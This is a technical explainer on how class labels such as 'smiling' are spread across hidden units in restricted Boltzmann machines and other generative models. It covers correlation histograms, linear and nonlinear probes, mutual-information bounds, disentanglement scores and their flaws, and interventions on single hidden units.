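# Entangled and disentangled hidden representations in generative models: why a class label can be spread across many units

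## What it means for a label to be spread across hidden units

A generative model learns the regularities in a collection of examples, such as photographs or protein sequences, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Most such models contain hidden units, internal variables that the model computes or samples and that do not appear in the data. The values of the hidden units for one example make up the model's representation of that example. People who use these models often want to know which hidden units represent a label, meaning a property that people or a rule attach to each example, such as whether a face is smiling or which digit an image shows. Researchers call a representation disentangled when a label maps to one or a few hidden units and the others are unrelated to it, and entangled when the label is spread across many units that also respond to other things.

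The CelebA dataset holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling". Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2023), in *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, reduced the photographs to black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained a model with 5,000 hidden units on them, without the attributes. They then generated 10,000 images, starting each time from random pixels. The results were recognisable faces, some smiling and some not, some with glasses and some without, so the model had learnt a distribution that covers both classes. They concluded that information about the label was spread across the hidden units rather than held in a single one, as in the three other datasets they studied. For smiles, the evidence is the correlations between the units and the label. In a more direct test,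 which used simulated magnets, they flipped the unit of an ordinary model that correlated best with the label, and the label did not flip.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The model in that study is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1986 under the name Harmonium, according to *Stochastic Neural Networks for Quantum Devices* (2026). Deep networks now often outperform it, but *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025) argues that it remains useful because one can inspect and analyse it, and reviews recent applications to brain recordings, protein families and immune receptors. These properties also make it useful for showing what entanglement is, since every quantity involved has a short formula.

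An RBM has two layers. The visible layer holds the data, with one variable vᵢ per pixel, equal to 1 if the pixel is on and 0 if it is off. The hidden layer holds further variables hⱼ, which are also 0 or 1 in the face model. A weight wᵢⱼ links each visible unit to each hidden unit. No weight links two units of the same layer, and this is the restriction in the name. Every joint setting of the two layers has an energy,

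E(v, h) = − Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼhⱼ − Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)hⱼ

and a probability that falls as the energy rises,

P(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

The numbers gᵢ and θⱼ are biases, which make single units more or less likely to be on regardless of the rest. Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining quantity is the hidden-unit input,

Iⱼ(v) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ

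which is the weighted sum of the visible variables that reaches hidden unit j.

Now hold the image fixed. The energy contains no term that multiplies two hidden units together, so e^(−E) splits into a product with one factor per hidden unit, and the hidden units become independent of one another. (A general Boltzmann machine, which has links inside the layers, lacks this property, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) points out.) Each hidden unit is then a biased coin:

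P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θⱼ − Iⱼ(v)))

A unit with bias −1 and weights 2, 1 and −3 on three pixels receives an input of 3 when only the first two pixels are on, and it comes on with probability 0.88. If the last pixel is on as well, the input drops to 0 and the probability to 0.27. The state hⱼ depends on the image only through the input Iⱼ, so it can never contain more information about a label than Iⱼ does. This is one reason why Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues look for labels in the inputs rather than the states. Hidden units need not be binary, and Di Sarra and colleagues discuss several alternatives, including real-valued ones, but the weighted sum typically stays the same.

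The argument also runs the other way. With the hidden units fixed, the pixels are independent coins:

P(vᵢ = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ))

Gibbs sampling generates an image by alternating between the two formulas. It starts from any image, real or random, draws a 0 or 1 for every hidden unit given the image, then draws a 0 or 1 for every pixel given the hidden units, and repeats. After enough rounds, the images follow the model's distribution regardless of the starting image. Each of the 10,000 faces took 5,000 rounds. A smile switch, if the model had one, would be a hidden unit that someone could hold at 1 through all the rounds to get smiling faces and at 0 to get faces that aren't smiling.

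Training looks for weights and biases that make the real images probable. Summing over all hidden states gives the probability of an image by itself,

P(v) = (1/Z) · e^(Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ) · Πⱼ (1 + e^(θⱼ + Iⱼ(v)))

in which each hidden unit contributes one factor. The objective is the log-likelihood, the average of log P(v) over the dataset, and its slope with respect to a weight works out as

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩_data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩_model

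The first average is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when the visible layer is set to real images. The second is how often they are on together in images the model generates. The weight increases if the pairing is more common in the data, decreases if it is more common in the model, and stops changing when the two are equal. The formula doesn't include labels, so smiling can affect the weights only through its effect on the pixel statistics, and no term favors concentrating that effect in one unit.

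The model average is the hard part to compute, because an exact calculation would have to cover all 2^4096 possible images. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues instead kept 100 Gibbs chains running throughout training and advanced them after every update, a method called persistent contrastive divergence. The face model took 500,000 updates. Di Sarra and colleagues mention a known weakness of such approximations, which is that the likelihood can be high while the samples are poor, mainly because the chains have not converged.

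### Hidden units in other generative models

Other generative models have hidden units too, though the term covers rather different objects.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden variables, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into an image. Training minimises an approximation to the negative log-likelihood under a fixed prior on the hidden variables, and researchers usually use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues explain in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019).

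A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks: a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones and whose output provides the generator's training signal. The GAN's hidden units are the entries of the random vector and the activations in the generator's inner layers.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. The starting noise has as many dimensions as the final image, so people tend to look for labels in the denoising network's hidden activations instead.

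A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its hidden units are the neurons in its layers and the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output.

### Three questions about one label

Asking where smiling is in a hidden layer runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the hidden units contain the label at all, so that somebody who had them but not the image could work out, for example, whether a face was smiling. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues call this property explicitness in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022), a review of the metrics in use. Researchers usually test for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the hidden layer. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues did this and got an area under the curve above 0.9 in all four of their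 datasets. The area under the curve is the chance that the classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.

A label is spread across hidden units when no single unit or handful of units is enough to read or set it. Carbonneau and colleagues call the opposite property compactness, and some authors call it completeness.

Units that carry a label may also be mixed, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Neuroscientists call this mixed sensitivity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls it polysemanticity and contrasts it with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would respond to only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. The literature on metrics calls the absence of mixing modularity. According to *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors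 of Variation* (2024), Ridgeway and Mozer, and separately Eastwood and Williams, each arrived at a set of three such properties in 2018.

### A label in two units

The smallest example that shows all of this has two units. Let u be the label, +1 for smiling and −1 for not smiling. Let s be a nuisance feature, something else about the image that has no bearing on the label, such as whether the light comes from the left (+1) or the right (−1). Suppose that u and s are independent and that each value is equally likely. One possible hidden layer stores them as they are, with u in one unit and s in the other. Another stores

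a = (u + s)/√2 and b = (u − s)/√2

| Face | u | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling, light from the left | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| smiling, light from the right | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| not smiling, light from the left | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| not smiling, light from the right | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The second code is the first one measured along axes at 45 degrees to the originals. It keeps all the information, since (a + b)/√2 gives back u exactly and (a − b)/√2 gives back s. But neither unit alone is the label, and each has a correlation of only 1/√2, about 0.71, with u. The value of a determines the label when it is 1.41 or −1.41. When a is 0, which happens half the time, the label has to be guessed, so the best guess from a alone is right in 75% of cases.

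Setting the label is harder than reading it. A smiling face with the light from the left has a = 1.41 and b = 0. Changing a to −1.41 gives an unsmiling face with the light from the right. A smaller change to a does not help, because changing a by d moves both the decoded u and the decoded s by d/√2. Removing the smile without changing the light requires changing both units together, from (1.41, 0) to (0, −1.41). This is easy enough with two units, but Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues describe the difficulty of doing it with 5,000 binary units, many of which are only weakly related to the label and all of which also encode other parts of the face.

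Spreading and mixing come together in this example, but they need not. The codes below all store the same u and s.

| Code | Can one read u? | Units that carry u | Do those units also carry s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and s in one unit each | yes | one | no |
| a and b | yes | two | yes |
| 100 noisy copies of u, and s in one unit | yes, almost always | 100 | no |
| a single unit equal to 2u + s | yes, from its sign | one | yes |
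| s in both units | no | none | does not arise |

Each of the 100 noisy copies is the label plus its own random error with a standard deviation of 3. A single copy has a correlation of 0.32 with the label and gives the right answer 63% of the time, while the sign of the average over all 100 is right more than 99.9% of the time. The label is spread across all the units, yet shifting all 100 would change only the smile. The unit equal to 2u + s is the reverse case, because it holds the label by itself but also holds something else. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) makes the same distinction with rectangles of length x and width y. A code that stores x, x², y and y³ uses two units for each factor, but no unit mixes the factors. A code with only one unit cannot spread a factor but may well mix several.

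Units can also fail to match labels because they represent specific features that have no label. Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025), in *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, trained an RBM on music by Bach, encoded as binary grids of pitch against time. They switched on each hidden unit separately and computed the pattern it induced in the visible layer. The patterns mostly captured local textures in time and pitch, and there were no dedicated units for melodies, chords and keys, the labels a musician would use.

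### Distributed codes and disputed definitions

A spread label is easy to confuse with a distributed representation, which is an older and broader idea. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, starts from the opposing hypothesis of local representation, that individual neurons correspond directly to interpretable variables, and observes that some neurons seem to but many do not. A strictly local code for the four faces in the example would use four units, one per face. The plain code of u and s uses two and represents each face as a combination of their values, so it is distributed, and it is also as disentangled as a code can be. Carbonneau and colleagues report that most authors require a disentangled representation to be distributed in this sense, with the input as a composition of factors and each factor in its own dimensions. Olah (2023), in *Distributed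 Representations*, separates two ideas that the term covers, composition and superposition. The plain code uses composition. Superposition packs more features into a layer than it has units, as overlapping directions, which makes mixed units unavoidable.

Researchers still disagree about what disentanglement requires. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, found no generally agreed definition, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* found none six years later. In the most familiar definition, which goes back to Bengio and colleagues (2013), a change in one dimension of the representation corresponds to a change in one factor of variation and leaves the other factors unchanged. Higgins and colleagues start instead from transformations of the world, such as moving or recolouring an object, and require each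 kind of transformation to act on its own part of the representation, which may include several units.

In the two-unit code, a and b are entangled by the definition of Bengio and colleagues. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proposes a broader definition, under which factors must lie along perpendicular directions, but these need not line up with single units. By that standard the same code is disentangled, since u runs along one diagonal and s along the other, and a linear readout isolates each. The argument for the broader definition is that single neurons have no special status. This seems right for reading a label, because a probe that adds up many units works as well as one that looks at a single unit. It is less convincing for setting a label in an RBM with binary units, because binary values can't move smoothly along a diagonal, so many units have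 to be flipped together.

Compactness is also disputed. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of an angle. Stored in one unit as a number from 0 to 2π, it jumps at the full turn, whereas its sine and cosine, stored in two units, vary smoothly. They add that some factors, such as facial expression, are probably too complex for one dimension. It may therefore be more reasonable to hope that a smiling label is stored in a few units than in one.

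Authors also differ on whether the factors have to be statistically independent. *L-VAE* (2025) assumes that they are, and treats the data as the product of independent Gaussian sources. Real labels are seldom independent. Carbonneau and colleagues note that in pictures of fruit, colour depends on the type of fruit. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) adopts a causal definition, under which correlated features can still count as disentangled if neither causes the other. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) drops the independence requirement and bases disentanglement on orthogonal influence. On that basis, it disputes the view, which Locatello and colleagues had backed with a proof, that no method can disentangle unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about models and data. A correlation between a unit and two labels therefore does not by itself prove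 that the unit is mixed, because the labels may occur together in the dataset.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues acknowledge the debate and use a modest definition in which interesting features should map to one or a few dimensions of the hidden layer, and the other dimensions should not correlate with the label. This rules out a label spread across many units, but it doesn't restrict what else the label's own unit may encode, so a unit equal to 2u + s would pass. Even after finding a unit that separates smiling from unsmiling faces, one still has to check whether changing that unit leaves the rest of the face the same.

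## Measuring the spread: correlations, probes and mutual information

Changing hidden units one at a time and generating new images after each change is slow when a model has 5,000 units. Researchers therefore usually start by measuring how strongly each unit varies with the label across the dataset.

### The correlation between a label and a unit

For each hidden unit j, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between the label u and the hidden-unit input Iⱼ,

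ρⱼ = (⟨uIⱼ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨Iⱼ⟩) / (σ(u) · σ(Iⱼ))

where the angle brackets are averages over the dataset and σ is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is the same whether one writes the label as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the input, so multiplying all of a unit's weights by ten leaves its correlation unchanged.

For a yes-or-no label the formula has a simpler form. If a share p of the examples have the label, and the average input is m₁ for them and m₀ for the others, then

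ρⱼ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ(Iⱼ)

so the correlation measures how far apart the two averages are, relative to how much the input varies overall. In an RBM the input is a weighted sum of pixels, which means that m₁ − m₀ is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the average smiling face and the average unsmiling face. That difference, with one number per pixel, is the label direction, q(1). A unit correlates with smiling if its weights line up with q(1), for example if they are positive on pixels that are on more often in smiling faces. If its weights are orthogonal to q(1), its correlation is exactly zero.

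The table shows how well the label can be guessed at each correlation. It assumes that half the examples have the label and that the input follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. The gap is the distance between the two class averages, measured in within-class standard deviations.

| Correlation | Gap between the classes | Right guesses from this unit alone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 54% | 0.56 |
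| 0.3 | 0.63 | 62% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 72% | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | 98% | above 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.5, which would be impressive in many sciences, still leaves more than a quarter of the guesses wrong.

To show all the units at once, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues plot a histogram of the absolute values of ρⱼ. The sign doesn't matter, because a unit whose input rises for unsmiling faces is as useful as one whose input rises for smiling faces. If the label sits in one or a few units, the histogram has a pile near zero and a few outliers far to the right. If hundreds of units lie between, say, 0.3 and 0.6, the label is spread and each of these units predicts it fairly well. If nearly all units are close to zero, the model may not have learnt the label, or the label may be spread very thinly or present in a form that correlations don't pick up.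 The protein model in their study has low correlations throughout, while the magnet and digit models have a tail of higher ones.

Class imbalance and chance can both distort these correlations. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is largest when the classes are equal in size, so a rare label has low correlations even when the classes are well separated. With a gap of 2 within-class standard deviations, the correlation is 0.71 if half of the examples have the label and 0.40 if only 5% do. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues weighted their roughly 11,000 bacterial and 38,000 eukaryotic protein sequences so that both classes counted equally. Across 10,000 examples, an input unrelated to the label will have a correlation of around 0.01 in either direction by chance, and the largest among 5,000 such inputs will be around 0.04.

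### Why the inputs and not the states

As the previous section noted, a state can't contain more information about a label than the input behind it. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. The entropy H(u) of a label is the uncertainty about it in bits, which is 1 for a yes-or-no label with equal classes. The mutual information between u and some variable x is the average drop in that uncertainty once one knows x,

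MI(u; x) = H(u) − H(u | x)

The mutual information MI(u; x) between a label u and an input x is zero only if the two are independent. If one computes or samples y from x without using u again, MI(u; y) can't exceed MI(u; x), because processing can lose information about u but can't add any. This is the data processing inequality. It applies to an RBM because the model samples its hidden states from the inputs alone.

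Suppose a unit has bias 0 and its input is +1 for every smiling face and −1 for every other face. The input determines the label, so it holds 1 bit of information about it. The unit turns on with probability 0.73 for smiling faces and 0.27 for the others, so a single sample of its state holds only 0.16 bits. If the inputs contain no information about a label, the states can't contain any either. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues need this guarantee when they try to remove a label from part of a model. But finding a label in the inputs does not prove that much of it reaches the states.

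The theorem is also about information, not correlation. Suppose an input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the label is whether it is positive. The correlation of the input with the label is 0.87. If the weights are scaled up until the unit switches on almost exactly at zero, the correlation of the state with the label is close to 1, although the input and the state both contain the whole label.

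### How weak units add up

A correlation of 0.1 is nearly worthless in one unit, but 400 such units may be worth a great deal, depending on how their errors are related. Suppose that each input, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is a weak copy of the label plus noise,

xⱼ = r·u + √(1 − r²)·eⱼ

Here u also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise eⱼ has standard deviation 1 and is unrelated to u. Each unit then has a correlation of r with the label. Since the units are all alike, the best linear combination of M of them is their average,

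x̄ = r·u + √(1 − r²)·ē

where ē is the average of the noise terms. If these are independent, ē has a variance of 1/M. The squared correlation R² between the average and the label is the part of the variance that comes from u divided by the total variance, so

R² = r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/M) = Mr² / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

With r = 0.1 and M = 400, R² is 4/4.99, or 0.80, so the combined correlation R is about 0.90. The accuracy of the guess rises from 54% with one unit to 98% with all 400.

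If the noise terms of any two units have correlation c, the variance of ē becomes (1 + (M − 1)c)/M, which approaches c rather than zero as M grows. With c = 0.1, the same 400 units reach a combined correlation of only 0.30.

| Units, each with correlation 0.1 | Combined correlation R, independent noise | Right guesses | Combined correlation R, noise correlated at 0.1 | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
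| 1 | 0.10 | 54% | 0.10 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.22 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.29 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 98% | 0.30 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | 0.30 | 62% |

Averaging removes errors that differ from unit to unit, but it can't remove an error that all the units share. For instance, if every unit that responds to smiles also responds a little to the lighting, averaging them won't separate the two, however many units there are.

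Shared noise does not always make the label harder to read. Suppose that half of the 400 units have a correlation of +0.1 with the label and the other half −0.1, and that the noise in every pair of units is still correlated at +0.1. Subtracting the average of one half from the average of the other adds up the signal and cancels the shared noise, so the combined correlation is again 0.90. A histogram of absolute correlations is identical in all three cases, with 400 units at 0.1, but the label can be read with 98% accuracy in two of them and 62% in the other.

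In general, the best linear combination has

R² = ρᵀC⁻¹ρ

where ρ is the list of correlations between the units and the label and C is the table of correlations between the units themselves. The histogram shows the first ingredient and nothing of the second, which for 5,000 units has about 12.5 million entries.

### What correlations miss

In the two-unit code from the previous section, units a and b each have a correlation of 0.71 with smiling, and together they determine it completely. A layer with two copies of a also has two units at 0.71, but the best guess is still right only 75% of the time because the second copy adds nothing. The histogram is the same for both layers, so it can't show whether the units hold the label jointly or are redundant.

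Correlation also measures only whether an input is higher on average in one class than in the other. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on the data but has zero correlation with the input to every possible unit. Let v be a vector of N independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the label be 1 if the length of v is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing v to −v reverses the sign of a unit's input, which is a weighted sum of the entries of v, but doesn't change the length or the label. Since v and −v are equally likely, positive and negative inputs cancel within each class, so the average input is zero in both classes whatever the weights.

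The inputs still carry information about the label. With N = 2 and one unit that copies the first number, an input above 1 or below −1 means that the length is greater than 1, and this happens 32% of the time. When the input is 0, the length is below 1 with a probability of 68%. The unit's input provides about 0.33 of the label's 0.97 bits, and a second unit that copies the other number provides the same amount. Together, the two inputs determine the label. The study uses this example to argue that requiring zero mutual information between the inputs and the label can be too strict, because here only an RBM with all its weights at zero meets that requirement.

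Measuring each unit's mutual information with the label would have caught this case, but it can miss others. Suppose two units are independently +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they agree. Each unit alone has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the label, but the two together determine it exactly. So any measurement of one unit at a time can miss a label that depends on a combination of units.

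### Probes

A probe addresses this by looking at all the units together. The simplest is linear. It predicts

P(u = 1 | I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b − Σⱼ aⱼIⱼ))

and one fits the numbers aⱼ and b on part of the labelled data and tests the predictions on the rest.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues show that the best linear probe can do no better than guess from how common each class is if and only if every unit has a correlation of exactly zero with the label. The argument starts from the guessing probe, which has all aⱼ at zero and b set to match the class sizes. The slope of its log-likelihood with respect to aⱼ is ⟨uIⱼ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨Iⱼ⟩, the numerator of the correlation. If all these slopes are zero, the guessing probe maximizes the log-likelihood, because the log-likelihood is concave. If any slope is not zero, changing that aⱼ improves the probe.

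A linear probe therefore fails on the Gaussian example. A probe that also receives the products IⱼIₖ, including the squares, succeeds, since the sum of the squares gives the squared length. The probe can also be a neural network. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained 36 classifiers, one linear and the others with one or two hidden layers of up to 1,024 units each.

People usually report a probe's AUC rather than its accuracy because accuracy depends on the class sizes. If 90% of the faces are unsmiling, a probe that always predicts "unsmiling" has 90% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

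A more powerful probe can extract more information about a label, but its success is weaker evidence that the layer makes the label easy to read. For example, an image might have three black-and-white pixels that feed a single unit with weights 1, 2 and 4. The eight possible images give the unit eight different inputs, 0 to 7, so the input identifies the image and any label determined by it. The same is true of almost any real-valued weights, trained or random, because different sets of pixels almost never add up to exactly the same number. In principle, then, the first hidden unit of an untrained model has all the information about smiling. No practical classifier could extract it from there, so it is more useful to measure how easily a probe of limited complexity can read the label. If a linear probe succeeds, the label is easy to read from the layer. If only a large network succeeds, the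 network may have computed the label from features equally available in the pixels, so it makes sense to compare it with the same network trained on the pixels or on an untrained model's hidden units.

### A lower bound on mutual information

Computing the mutual information between a label and thousands of inputs directly is not feasible, because it would require an estimate of their joint distribution. A probe provides a lower bound. Let L be the average, over held-out examples, of the log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. No probe can on average do better than the true conditional probabilities, for which L equals −H(u | I). This is Gibbs' inequality, and it gives

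MI(u; I) ≥ H(u) + L

For two equal classes, H(u) is 1 bit. If a probe always assigns 90% to its answer and is right 90% of the time, L is −0.47 bits, and the inputs contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. If it assigns 99.9% to its answer and is still right only 90% of the time, L is almost −1 bit, and the bound is almost zero. The bound therefore depends on how well the probe's confidence matches its accuracy, and a low value may be due to the probe rather than the inputs.

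Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues train classifiers of increasing complexity and take the highest bound as the estimate. More complex classifiers give tighter bounds as long as they don't overfit. When the bound stops rising with complexity, it is probably near the true value. For the digits 0 and 1, for example, it levels off close to the maximum of 1 bit. If it levels off well below the maximum, there may be less information to find, or the classifiers may be unable to extract all of it.

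### Which units does a probe rely on?

A good probe score shows that the layer contains the label, but not how many units it is spread across. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues find that, for digits, the weights aⱼ of the best linear classifier are spread across all the hidden units, and conclude from this that the information is distributed across the representation. They may well be right, but the weights are weak evidence for that conclusion.

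Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem for recordings of brain activity, where channels correspond to the units discussed here. If one channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat, the best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size, although the second channel contains none of the signal. In their other example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other 0.04, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class because the second channel's noise helps to cancel the first channel's. Haufe and colleagues write that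 non-zero weights on several channels justify only the inference that at least one of those channels contains the signal.

Weights can also spread out because units resemble one another. If two units are exact copies, every split of the weight between them gives the same predictions. A penalty on the squared weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, is smallest when the weight is split equally, so a hundred copies of a unit that contains the whole label would each get a hundredth of the weight. With a penalty on the absolute weights, the weight tends to go to one of several near-copies, so the pattern of weights may reflect the penalty more than the model. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists high correlations between predictors as one reason that maps of such weights are hard to interpret.

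Haufe and colleagues also provide a correction, which for a single probe replaces each unit's weight with the covariance between that unit and the probe's output. In their second example this changes the weights from (1, 2) to a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second channel. Brain researchers use the correction, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, to find out which regions contribute to a decoded decision. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected pattern is proportional to the covariance between each unit and the label. That covariance is the numerator of ρⱼ, so the corrected weights give much the same information as the histogram and miss what it misses.

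A better way to measure the spread is to train a probe on only k units, test it on held-out data, and repeat with larger k to see how accuracy grows. Researchers who study language models call this sparse probing. If the label is encoded in one unit, accuracy doesn't improve beyond k = 1. For the units with independent noise in the table above, accuracy rises from 54% with one unit to 84% with 100 and 98% with all 400.

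Choosing the units is difficult because 400 units give about 83 billion possible sets of five, too many to test. Taking the k units with the highest correlations is quick, but it would leave out the heartbeat channel, which is uncorrelated with the signal but makes it readable. Adding units one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the probe most, would find that channel, since it helps once the first unit is in place. This method would still miss the two units whose agreement is the label, because neither helps without the other. The curve therefore gives an upper limit on how many units are needed for a given accuracy.

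The curve also doesn't measure redundancy. If a hundred units each hold an exact copy of the label, one unit is enough for a perfect probe, and the curve looks the same as when only one unit has the label. To tell these cases apart, one can remove the best units instead of keeping them, retrain the probe on the rest, and count how many must be removed before the accuracy falls.

### Disentanglement scores

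Research on disentanglement often condenses all this into one number. Three scores are common, and Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe how each works.

- SAP, or separated attribute predictability, predicts a label from each unit by itself and takes the difference between the best unit's score and the second-best unit's.
- MIG, the mutual information gap, takes the same difference between the two units with the most mutual information, and divides it by the entropy of the label so that the maximum is 1.
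- DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a predictor for each label on all the units together and takes from it how important each unit was. The disentanglement part is high if each unit is important for only one label. Completeness is high if each label depends on only one unit, and informativeness is how well the predictor does.

With several labels, one averages SAP and MIG over them. Completeness, SAP and MIG measure whether a label is spread, while the disentanglement part of DCI measures whether units are mixed.

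Sepliarskaia and colleagues checked whether such scores are high for every code that has the property they measure and low for every code that lacks it. They tested the disentanglement part of DCI on a code with 11 units and 11 factors (the underlying properties of the data, which serve as labels), giving each unit an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the ten others. The score was only 0.6, because it depends on entropy, which many tiny contributions can make large. They also found a high score, 0.957, for a code in which one unit captures one factor perfectly and a second unit captures very little of anything. This example is a weaker objection to DCI, since its informativeness part would show that the second factor is nearly missing.

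For SAP, they stored each of two factors, raised to the 15th power, in its own unit. Each unit determines its factor exactly, but SAP was only 0.32 because it uses a linear fit. They then stored the two factors unchanged and added a third unit holding the sum of both factors raised to the 25th power. They report a SAP of 0.98. Calculating it directly from the definition gives about 0.90, which is still far too high for a representation in which each factor affects two units.

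Another score, FactorVAE, holds one factor fixed, varies the others and records which unit varies least. A simple classifier then predicts the fixed factor from that unit. The test code had three units, each a blend of three factors with weights such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. It still got a perfect score of 1, because fixing a factor always made one particular unit vary slightly less than the others, and the classifier uses only which unit that is, not how much less it varies.

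MIG passed both tests, and Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, also prefer mutual information to correlation and linear accuracy because it covers nonlinear relations. But Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, point out that SAP and MIG compare only the top two units, so neither score shows whether a label lies in two units or in many more, and MIG is zero in both cases.

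Both groups propose replacements. Hsu and colleagues divide the best unit's mutual information by the sum over all units, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Julka and colleagues use what they call exclusivity, the largest value minus the root mean square of all the others. The table shows both formulas applied to one yes-or-no label in a layer of 100 units.

| Where the label is | MIG | Ratio of Hsu and colleagues | Exclusivity of Julka and colleagues |
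|---|---|---|---|
| in one unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| an exact copy in each of two units | 0 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| an exact copy in each of 100 units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in one unit that equals 2u + s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two units each hold a copy of the label, the three scores range from "completely spread" to "almost perfectly compact", and which seems right depends on whether the second copy matters. All three scores are perfectly compact for the unit that mixes the label with an unrelated feature s, because they measure only how many units hold the label.

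Scores based on mutual information also depend on the estimation method. The usual method sorts a unit's values into bins and counts them, and both Hsu and colleagues and Julka and colleagues found the result sensitive to the choice of bins. Binning also gives a small positive value for units unrelated to the label. With 20 bins and 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.0014 bits per unit. Over 4,999 irrelevant units, it adds up to nearly 7 bits, which would lower the ratio from 1 to about 0.13 for a label that one unit encodes perfectly. Hsu and colleagues avoid bins by using an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points.

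Carbonneau and colleagues report that, in the large comparison by Locatello and colleagues, five out of six scores agreed with one another on a simple dataset of drawn shapes, but only mildly on more realistic datasets. The result can therefore depend on the choice of score, and a single score for a model of faces is hard to interpret without the histogram and the probe results.

### Changing a unit

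All these measurements describe how units relate to labels in existing data. They don't establish whether a unit controls the label. To test that, one changes the unit and looks at the output. In an RBM, one holds hⱼ at 1 and then at 0 during Gibbs sampling and compares how often the label occurs. A person can judge the output, or a classifier trained on real data can do so for labels that people can't see, such as whether a protein is bacterial.

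It is possible to work out what this test measures. Summing the other hidden units out of the RBM's formula gives

P(v | hⱼ = 1) / P(v | hⱼ = 0) = constant · e^(Iⱼ(v))

so switching the unit on makes each image more likely or less likely according to its input. Suppose that the input is exactly 2 higher for smiling faces than for all other faces. Switching the unit on then multiplies the odds of a smile by e², or about 7.4, and if half of the faces smile with the unit off, 88% do with it on. Now divide all the weights of the unit by 100. The input is only 0.02 higher for smiling faces, and the share of smiles goes from 50% to 50.5%. The correlation with the label is 1 in both cases. A probe would read the label perfectly from either unit, too, provided that it can scale up its own weights. Only the intervention reveals that one unit is a switch and the other is not.

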